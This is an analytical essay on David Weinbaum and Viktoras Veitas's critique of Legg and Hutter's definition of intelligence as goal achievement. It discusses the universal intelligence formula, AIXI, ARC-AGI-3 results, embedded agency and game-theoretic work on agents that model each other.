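# David Weinbaum's critique of defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

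## Legg and Hutter's definition and the people who challenged it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, replied that the definition assumes there is already an agent, a goal and a boundary between the agent and everything else. In their view, the process that forms these may also be intelligent, and the definition leaves it out.

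AI researchers still use the definition. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw on the formula in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, to characterise artificial general intelligence (roughly the level of a median human) and artificial superintelligence (better than large groups of human experts at virtually everything). They say they do not mean the score literally.

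### Where the definition came from

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit machines whose senses, bodies and surroundings might be nothing like a human's, but they started with human intelligence. They had gathered seventy-odd definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), and for *Universal Intelligence* they set out ten by psychologists and looked for what the ten had in common. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, had written of adapting oneself to circumstances. David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard, wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg wrote of skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life.

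Legg and Hutter saw all of these as describing an individual dealing with something outside itself. They also saw an idea of success, which implies a goal, and an emphasis on learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. They put this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The ten definitions agree partly because Legg and Hutter picked them for taking a similar perspective. They discussed other definitions separately and argued that most were compatible with their own. One of these, H. Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity", emphasizes the growth of new abilities. Legg and Hutter thought it raised the question of how quickly an agent must learn. Of all the definitions they discussed, it is perhaps the closest to what Weinbaum and Veitas later found missing.

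### Agent, environment and reward

Legg and Hutter made their definition precise using a framework already standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment first sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the agent's present situation is. The agent then takes an action, the environment sends a new observation and reward, and the cycle repeats.

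Mathematically, the agent, written π, is a rule that takes the whole history of the exchange and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, written μ, is a rule of the same kind for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't specify how either works internally, so π could be a program or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

Their example is the Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle a player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise, and the game repeats. The player is the agent and the guesses are its actions. The environment consists of the coins, the tossing and the payout. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is 0 or 1 dollar.

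With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one head. If each coin instead landed heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads would come up 64 per cent of the time, and an agent that kept count would eventually switch its guess to two. It would do well in either version of the game without being told which one it was playing.

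Goals are harder to fit into this picture than actions. Legg and Hutter set goals through rewards, as animal trainers do. If a designer built a goal into the agent, each agent would have only one, and explaining a goal in words would require the agent to have a good command of language, which even dogs lack. Legg and Hutter's agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes. But the environment determines what earns the reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, so a tester can give the same agent a new goal by changing the environment.

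Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback of this method when they discuss tests on animals. A subject that does badly may be unable to do the task or may never have worked out what the task was, and the result alone does not show which.

### The formula

A general score has to cover many environments, so Legg and Hutter had to decide which ones count. They include every environment whose probability rule a computer could calculate, however complicated the rule is. An environment can involve chance, because only the probabilities have to be computable. A fair coin qualifies, even though nobody can compute the sequence of heads and tails it will produce.

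Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent does in an environment by its total reward, which they require never to exceed 1. Without a limit, the total could grow forever in an environment that never ends. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but this limits how far ahead the agent has reason to look (about 20 steps for a discount factor of 0.95). Whatever the rate, some tasks require looking further ahead.

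The Two Coins Game as they describe it breaks this rule. It would follow the rule if the prize were half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. A player who always guessed one head could then expect a total of 0.5, and a player who always guessed no heads could expect 0.25. This expected total is V(π, μ), the value that agent π achieves in environment μ.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor well is part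 of intelligence, and that a measure of intelligence should on average favour agents that use it.

For simplicity itself they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop will print it. A long random string usually has a high one, because no program much shorter than the string will do. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which gives the weight 2^(−K(μ)) and the formula:

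Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all the admitted environments. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An invented example with only two environments, one simple and one complex, illustrates the arithmetic. Agent A performs well in the simple environment and poorly in the complex one, while agent B performs moderately well in the simple environment and well in the complex one.

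| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1125 | 0.0750 |
| Complex | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.0281 |
| Total | | | | | about 0.119 | about 0.103 |

B has the higher plain average, 0.75 against A's 0.55, but A gets the higher score because the simple environment counts four times as much. The full formula also heavily favors simple environments. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at 100 or below.

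K also depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to measure program length. In 2007 Legg and Hutter thought this nearly harmless, since changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But a few bits can matter. If a different machine swapped the two complexities in the invented case, A would fall to about 0.053 and B would rise to about 0.131. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the problem is general and called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". Weinbaum's complaint is separate, because the formula would still begin with an agent and an environment even if researchers agreed on one machine.

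Under this formula Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low. It earns a lot of reward in chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records in a table which actions have earned reward after which observations. The learner takes the action that looks best nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it learns simple regularities in almost any environment. Its score rises if its designer lets it remember its own recent actions or look two rewards ahead instead of one. Legg and Hutter use the ranking's agreement with intuition as part of their case that the formula measures intelligence.

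The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and simpler ones as more probable, and it revises those probabilities after each observation and reward. It considers how its interaction with the environment could continue and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter derived the score from Hutter's work on AIXI, so it is not very surprising that no agent can beat it.

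Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because K is not computable. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for something would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition doesn't have to be a test. A practical test could run an agent through a sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. Algorithms that approximate AIXI exist and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues describe them as impractical.

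### Weinbaum and Veitas

Weinbaum, who also uses the name Weaver, came to the subject from engineering. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *David R. Weinbaum (Weaver), M.Sc*, he worked in research and development for the Israeli army, the Weizmann Institute of Science and the company Mercury Interactive between 1981 and 1992, and has a master's degree in electronics and computer engineering from Tel Aviv University. He and Veitas wrote the 2015 paper at the Global Brain Institute of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and in 2016 they published a journal version and a summary for that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. His 2018 doctoral thesis at the same university, *Open-Ended Intelligence*, gives the argument a metaphysical foundation taken from the philosophers Henri Bergson, Gilbert Simondon and Gilles Deleuze. He published a book with the same title in 2022. According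 to CLEA's *Weaver D.R. Weinbaum*, he is now affiliated with the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), also at the Brussels university.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, praised the thesis. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, he compares it with Hutter's book on AIXI and judges that Weinbaum, though less technical, comes much closer to the crux of general intelligence. Goertzel is an ally of Weinbaum and wrote the preface to his book, but Weinbaum and Veitas had said that Goertzel's definition was open to the same criticism as Legg and Hutter's.

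Weinbaum and Veitas quote the one-sentence definition but say little about the arithmetic. They focus on the loop of actions, observations and rewards, in which they find four presumptions. They accept that all four are reasonable and pragmatic, and object only that a definition built on them cannot be fully general. The first is that the agent is distinct from its environment, with a definite boundary across which the two interact. The second is that the environment already exists, independent of any observer, so the agent can discover how it behaves and respond to it but cannot change what it is. The third is that there is a clearly defined goal, which the definition needs because rewards are not literally part of an environment, whose states are better or worse only relative to what the agent is trying to do. The fourth is that the agent can already store knowledge, weigh rewards and match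 actions to observations, although some evolutionary process must have produced these capacities.

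## The objection that goals are taken as given

Weinbaum and Veitas argue against the third presumption, a clearly defined goal, by pointing out that defining a goal also defines a problem, namely how to reach it. An intelligence that works only towards goals it already has is limited to those problems, so it "can hardly represent the ultimate generality of intelligence". Something must determine what the problems are before anyone can solve them. Weinbaum and Veitas think this can happen gradually and involves a kind of intelligence the definition overlooks. In their view, general intelligence "never starts with solving a problem but much earlier", with forming or identifying the problem.

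It is hard to dispute that goals come from somewhere, but less clear that whatever produces them is intelligent. Animals want food because natural selection favoured ancestors that ate, and many people accept this without thinking that natural selection is intelligent. Weinbaum and Veitas don't settle this question in their critique of the definition. They rely on the theory of open-ended intelligence they develop afterwards to answer it, so someone who rejects the theory can accept most of the critique without agreeing that whatever produces goals is intelligent.

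### Could one goal cover all the others?

Legg and Hutter deal with unknown environments by including all the computable ones and giving each a weight. Weinbaum and Veitas think it would be absurd to do the same for goals, with a "universal goal" that contains every particular goal. Whatever an agent did to achieve some of the goals would work against others, so it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Before it can act intelligently, it needs a perspective from which some outcomes matter more. They call defining a goal a "symmetry-breaking event" because all directions are equally good until the goal makes one better.

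Legg and Hutter never proposed a single goal of this kind, but their formula is closer to one than it may seem. Each environment's rule produces rewards as well as observations, so two environments can produce the same observations but reward opposite things. A sum over all environments is therefore also a sum over goals.

An invented example has just two such environments, with equal weight. In each round the agent chooses left or right. One environment rewards only left and the other only right. The correct choice in round k earns a reward of 2^(−k), so an agent that always chooses correctly earns 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, the maximum total that Legg and Hutter allow.

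| Policy | Total if left pays | Total if right pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Try left, switch if it pays nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

No policy can earn the full reward in both environments, because the agent has to make its first choice before it has any evidence about which one it is in. Choosing at random in the first round doesn't help, since the average is still at most 0.75. Weinbaum and Veitas are therefore right that actions serving one goal can harm another. But the agent that learns can lose only the first round, which matters this much here because it carries half of the total reward. If the game lasted a thousand rounds, each worth 0.001, the same agent would average 0.9995.

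Sometimes an agent can't recover from a wrong guess. If a wrong first choice ended the game, no policy could average more than 0.5. Legg and Hutter accept that intelligent agents will fail in some environments. In their example, a questioner lays twenty 10-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Every yes earns the player the note. Any intelligent player would be saying yes by the thirteenth note, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. Their measure rewards average performance, so an agent can do well on it without serving every goal.

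The universal-goal argument works better against a measure that treats all possible goals alike. Suppose the game lasts two rounds, the correct choice earns 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second, and the correct side can change between rounds. The correct sides can then be left both times, right both times, left then right, or right then left. An agent that always chooses left earns 0.75, 0, 0.5 and 0.25 in these cases. An agent that tries left and switches if it earns nothing gets 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 0. Both average 0.375, as does every other policy, because the result of the first round gives no information about the second.

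This is a small instance of a "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter mention that Edmonds used David Wolpert's theorem of this name to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. They reply that the theorem doesn't apply because they don't weight all environments equally. Over a long game, a program for "left always pays" is much shorter than a program for a typical irregular sequence of lefts and rights, so the steady environment gets more weight and an agent that learns from past rewards has an advantage.

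I think Weinbaum and Veitas's objection partly succeeds. A measure that is neutral between all goals can't distinguish a clever agent from a stupid one, so a measure of intelligence has to favour some goals over others. The formula does this through its preference for simplicity. But Legg and Hutter chose that preference when they wrote the formula, and no agent had to form it.

### Where the reward comes from

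In the left/right game, the agent has no reason to prefer either side until the first reward breaks the symmetry. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework can thus acquire a perspective gradually, much as Weinbaum and Veitas say it should. But it cannot influence which side is rewarded, because whoever specified the environment fixed that before the first round.

Legg and Hutter saw that putting the reward in the environment was artificial. Some critics had objected that total rewards in the universe need not stay below a limit. Legg and Hutter answered that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the universe itself does not assign rewards to particular agents. Humans make this interpretation internally, as when someone touches something hot and feels pain. Weinbaum and Veitas make nearly the same point when they object that environments do not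 literally give rewards.

Legg and Hutter also described a more accurate framework with three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent accordingly. They thought it sufficient for their purposes to include the goal system in the environment. If the two were separated in the left/right game, the environment would only register which side the agent chose, and the goal system would determine the reward. The agent would still face the same task. Separating the goal system would make the framework more realistic, but the goal would still be given from the start, with no account of how it arose.

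Legg and Hutter had a reason for not simply giving the agent control of its own rewards. A perfect agent could then award itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a human taking drugs, and the framework would become meaningless. Weinbaum and Veitas face a similar problem, because an agent that is free to form its own goals could form one that it has already achieved. If forming goals is to count as intelligent, there has to be some difference between doing it well and doing it badly. Weinbaum and Veitas don't establish that difference in their argument about problems, so they have to do so in their later account of how values emerge.

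Legg and Hutter also allowed that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but said that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This is reasonable for an agent that never pursues anything, but less convincing as an answer to Weinbaum and Veitas, who are interested in what happens before there is a goal. A newborn baby has no wish to play the piano, but ten years later the same child may practise every day. Other people can watch that interest develop, and it has obvious practical consequences for the child.

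A better defence of the goal-based definition is that agents often look for problems as a means to another goal. A medical researcher who wants to reduce deaths from malaria still has to decide what to study, and choosing a good question may matter more than skill in answering it. An environment that rewarded saving lives would therefore reward choosing a good question. Legg and Hutter make the same argument about creativity. They count it as relevant to the extent that it measurably affects performance, and they expect the effect to be significant.

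So the definition covers much of what Weinbaum and Veitas call identifying problems, because it covers any problem that an agent finds on the way to a goal it already has. It leaves out how the researcher came to care about malaria deaths. One could try to explain that by a broader goal, such as reducing suffering, but the same question arises about that goal.

### ARC-AGI-3

Researchers can now test how well AI systems work out a goal that nobody has explained to them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The games have no instructions, words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and a level ends when the player reaches its win condition.

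The test here deliberately requires a system to learn what the task is, which Legg and Hutter saw as a drawback in animal tests. A low score alone therefore does not show that the system failed to find the goal, because it may have understood the goal but planned badly.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and squaring the result. A system that took 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 would score 1%, but the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number, when finishing would earn only 4%. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the four frontier models on its official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. A model that finished every level would have scored at least about 4%, so these models must have failed to finish most levels. At least two of the ten people who tried each game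 completed it on first sight.

Progress since then has been fast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The setups therefore differ in memory, and neither includes instructions on how to win.

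These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI systems need someone to spell out their goals. They also go further than the left/right game, where the agent finds the goal by trying something and seeing whether it is rewarded. That would take far too long in ARC-AGI-3 because, apart from some easy opening levels, the foundation accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. A player has to make a plausible guess at the goal from how the game looks and behaves, and then test it.

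Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that does this systematically. It tries short batches of actions to test hypotheses about a game's rules, and it keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition without training on the test games. Prior knowledge helps as well. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud as they play, found that both people and language models infer some of a game's mechanisms before seeing them operate, often by analogy with familiar things.

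In all of this, the player is finding a goal that the foundation's developers had already set. They wrote a win condition for every level and made the first level of each game easy so that players could get their bearings. The prompt for the launch tests included the sentence "Your goal is to win." The human players had a similar incentive, since the foundation paid them five dollars for each game they completed. A player who ignored the win condition and arranged the coloured blocks in a pleasing pattern would have formed a goal but would score zero.

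*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests and describes it as deciding what to aim for without explicit instructions. An earlier report from the same foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), used the term "goal acquisition", which fits the games better. A player who is wrong about the goal will find out because the level won't end, but someone deciding what to do with their life, or which branch of science to go into, gets no such signal.

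Even finding other people's goals is harder outside the games. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. This is one commentator's judgement of one model, but it suggests that success in games with a definite win condition may not carry over to vague requests. In any case, the user's goal still comes from outside the model.

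ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals" and is considering how future benchmarks could evaluate "open-ended innovation". Such a benchmark would come closer to what Weinbaum and Veitas have in mind, especially if it let a system choose its own problems. But it would still need a standard for scoring those choices, because without one the judges couldn't say that one system had chosen better than another. If the standard were originality or usefulness, that would become the goal, and Legg and Hutter could treat the whole benchmark as one more environment. Weinbaum and Veitas accept a version of this difficulty when they write that the fewer assumptions one makes about intelligence, the harder it becomes to make the concept concrete and formal.

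## The objection that the agent and its environment are taken as given

A player who works out the hidden goal of a game, as in ARC-AGI-3, has to be an agent already. Weinbaum and Veitas think Legg and Hutter's definition also starts too late because it omits the processes by which an agent becomes separate from its surroundings. They further object that the definition lets the environment change the agent but not the reverse, and that it excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. The objection about separation is the strongest. The one about other agents is wrong as stated, but a narrower version identifies a real problem, which game theorists posed in 1993 and nobody solved in a general form until 2016.

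### Where the agent ends

The definition's boundary between agent and environment also fixes in advance what can pass between them. Nothing that happens in the Two Coins Game, for instance, could give the player a fourth possible guess or a new sense. Because the definition scores only finished agents, it leaves out the gradual process by which real boundaries often form. An animal, for example, starts as a single cell in an egg or a womb and only later becomes a separate creature.

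Weinbaum and Veitas connect this to an old philosophical problem, which they compare to the chicken and the egg. David Hume held that all knowledge comes from experience, and Legg and Hutter's agent likewise has to learn about its environment from what it observes. But experience seems to need someone to have it, so if everything in a mind comes from experience, it is hard to see who had the first one. Immanuel Kant answered that the mind brings some things with it, such as space and time, and uses them to make sense of what it perceives. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this assumes a primitive intelligence that exists before all experience, without explaining where it came from. They think Legg and Hutter follow Kant, because the agent has capacities and a goal before its first observation.

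Weinbaum and Veitas rely on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who tried to ask how someone who experiences and the objects they experience could arise together, without assuming that either already exists. They therefore want to ask what it means to become intelligent before asking what it means to be intelligent.

For a single animal, evolution answers the puzzle. A newborn can suck and see before it has any experience because those capacities evolved over many generations. As with goals, showing that agents have a history does not show that the process that produced them was intelligent. A definition of intelligence need not explain how agents form, just as a definition of height need not explain how people grow.

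Weinbaum and Veitas have a better argument when they ask how general an intelligence can be if built-in categories restrict it. AIXI is a hard case for them because it has so little built in. It doesn't assume space, for example, and would have to infer it. It does assume that actions and observations alternate, that it has a fixed set of each, and that simple explanations are more likely.

Legg and Hutter would reply to the boundary objection that their framework describes the roles of agent and environment, not their inner workings. The boundary therefore doesn't have to be a skin or a casing, and any division between something that acts and something that responds will do. This is a good answer to the charge that the definition needs a physically distinct agent, but whoever uses the definition must still decide where to draw the boundary.

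Suppose a player in the Two Coins Game has a poor memory and writes every result in a notebook. If the agent is the player plus the notebook, it remembers well and will notice biased coins. If the agent is the player alone, the notebook is part of an unusually helpful environment, and the player will do worse in all environments without one. The formula gives each agent a score but no reason to treat either score as the player's real intelligence.

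Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like this are unavoidable. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and claim that it can be measured only relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments made independently of the system. One of these commitments is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong with the person or with the surroundings depending on the activity. Similarly, in a learning program that uses a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, and the choice can affect which policy is optimal.

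The remaining commitments concern what counts as causing one's own actions, having a goal and adapting. An observer could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires some principle beyond the behaviour of the rock or thermostat. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

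Abel and colleagues do not cite Weinbaum and Veitas, but they too deny that an agent's boundary is simply given. They treat the boundary as a choice, which is arbitrary unless some principle, such as usefulness in prediction, gives a reason to prefer it. Weinbaum and Veitas instead hold that the boundary forms through interactions among the parts, and that the resulting individuality "does not depend on an external observer". For example, a bacterium has a membrane whether or not a biologist observes it. This seems slightly at odds with their complaint that Legg and Hutter treat the environment as independent of observers, although they add that an observer and the thing observed form a new system in which both change.

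The two views could be combined. A membrane is a good reason to draw a boundary around a cell, but a cell in a human body also belongs to an organ and a person, so someone still has to choose which boundary to use. Measurement can still be useful when it depends on such a choice. A train passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it against the train or the track, and either figure is useful if one says which it is. Universal intelligence could likewise be a score for an agent under a stated boundary, although the score would not explain how the boundary formed.

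### Who can change whom

Weinbaum and Veitas argue that the definition contains an unjustified asymmetry. The agent changes profoundly as it learns, but the environment can change only within limits fixed in advance. They even write that the agent cannot change the environment.

This is overstated. Under the environment's rule, μ, what happens next depends on everything the agent has done so far. If an agent cuts down an orchard for firewood, it will be warm this winter and have no apples next autumn. The same rule applies before and after the trees are cut down. The agent has changed its environment in the way that matters to it, but it has not changed the rule that connects felling trees with having no apples.

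The agent's rule, π, is fixed in the same sense as the environment's, and learning means that π gives different actions after different histories. So the formula is more symmetrical than Weinbaum and Veitas suggest, since neither side can rewrite the other's rule. They might answer that real interactions create possibilities nobody could have listed beforehand. But the results of a fixed rule can be very hard to predict, and often the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it.

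Weinbaum and Veitas are right to object to the separation between the two rules. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. They mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. But a blow to the head or a software update can change how a real agent thinks, as well as what it knows. The most serious omission is therefore the environment's influence on how the agent thinks, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas emphasise the agent's lack of influence on the environment.

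An agent that is part of its environment, rather than separate from it, is called an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why such agents are hard to describe formally. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world it models. The agent must also reason about itself as a physical thing, made of parts that can be modified and may work against each other.

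Three years before the critique, Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed a measure of intelligence for embedded agents in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They removed the separation between agent and environment in two steps. They first let the agent share its memory with the environment, so that the environment could alter it. Then they had the environment perform all the agent's computations, which subjects the agent to the environment's limits of time and space. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the environment.

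Orseau and Ring combined Legg's universal intelligence with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which measures a program by how well it can do on the machine that runs it. Their definition is still based on goals, because it measures the agent's success with a utility function, a rule that assigns values to possible histories. One can therefore accept much of what Weinbaum and Veitas say about the boundary between agent and environment and still define intelligence by goals.

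Removing the boundary between agent and environment creates its own difficulties. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider Orseau and Ring's approach a better fit for the real world than the traditional framework. But they show, in a model based on formal logic, that an agent reasoning naively about its future versions may put off an important task forever, because each version can leave the task to the next, confident that it will get done. Wyeth and Hutter think Orseau and Ring's most extreme model captures all the problems of embedded agents, but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. An even more open-ended theory would face the same doubt.

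Wyeth and Hutter examined a smaller change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts observations and rewards, and treats its own actions as coming from outside what it predicts. Their "joint AIXI" predicts actions, observations and rewards as a single sequence, as if the same laws produced them all. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

The proof uses a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each round and receives that number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never properly learns that the reward always matches the action. It keeps giving enough probability to exceptions that the probability of an unbroken run of matches falls towards zero as the run gets longer. Ordinary AIXI's model always gives the run at least some fixed positive probability.

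This is weaker evidence against joint AIXI than it sounds. No computer could generate the troublesome sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks them. Joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice. A technical correction also removes the failure. Some programs in the model may stop producing output, which makes the model's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the model eventually learn any environment that involves no chance, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Whether it can learn environments that involve chance is an open question.

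### Environments with other agents in them

Weinbaum and Veitas also say that the definition "excludes environments that are populated by other intelligent agents", because predicting how such agents will respond requires knowing something about their goals. They are especially interested in agents that meet as strangers and form their goals as they interact.

But many of the computable environments in Legg and Hutter's sum contain other agents. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose a side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. Suppose the second player always repeats the first player's previous choice. For the first player, this opponent is just a rule of the environment, under which choosing the same side as last time wins. An agent can learn the rule from its rewards without knowing what the opponent wants, or even that there is an opponent.

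The point holds for far cleverer opponents. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, if the game and the other players' strategies are computable, one program can simulate them all, so together they form a computable environment. The other players can learn and their aims can shift as they play, because a program can do both. So the definition allows other agents, including the strangers Weinbaum and Veitas describe, as long as a computer could run them.

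AIXI is not computable, however, so an environment containing a second AIXI is missing from the sum that defines universal intelligence and from the possibilities that AIXI considers. AIXI can model any number of computable agents, but not another AIXI. Real machines are computable and avoid this problem, but they have a related one. If program A predicts B by simulating it, and B predicts A in the same way, neither simulation will finish. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes this cycle and a second problem, in which a program predicts its own action and then does the opposite.

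Game theorists had met the difficulty in another form. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, each with beliefs about how the others play. If each player assigns positive probability to what the others actually do (a "grain of truth") and plays as well as possible given those beliefs, the players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who expect the others to choose from that set.

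*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of strategies that contains the best response for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A player who believes the opponent is using one of these strategies will cooperate until a defection seems too likely and then defect, which is itself a strategy in the set. But adding tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, leaves the best response outside the set. Adding that response changes what players believe, which changes the best response again.

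Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the same device. The contrary program, for example, queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle gives as less likely. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random, half the time each way. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

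With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a set that contains all computable strategies and the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the set. A version of AIXI that uses the oracle can therefore consider that its opponents may be its equals. An ordinary program can only approximate the oracle through a series of improving guesses, and nobody can tell how close a given guess is.

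A grain of truth does not ensure that players approach an equilibrium when they don't know the game. In an example from the same paper, two players of matching pennies each believe that if they change their pattern of play, they will probably never earn anything again. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads, so the second wins only a third of the time. The second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but its belief keeps it from trying. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while. Players who use this method approach an equilibrium even in games they don't know. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original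 case, and they supplied the full statement and proof.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI with a reflective oracle can model agents as capable as itself but still treats its own decisions as coming from outside the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also remove this separation. Their agent forms beliefs about a "universe", a single probability rule that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent is uncertain about its own future actions as well as the rest of the world.

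This changes how the agent behaves when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent will defect, since 1 is better than 0.6 and 0.2 is better than 0. An agent that expects the copy to choose as it does compares only 0.6 with 0.2, and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating is rational here, because neither choice causes the other. Meulemans and colleagues think it is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

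They also show that a preference for simplicity leads to such reasoning. A universe with two copies of one program takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated programs, so the agent starts out giving extra weight to the idea that others resemble it. The resemblance can also mislead the agent, which may take its own departure from habit as evidence that it lives in a bad universe, and so never discover otherwise.

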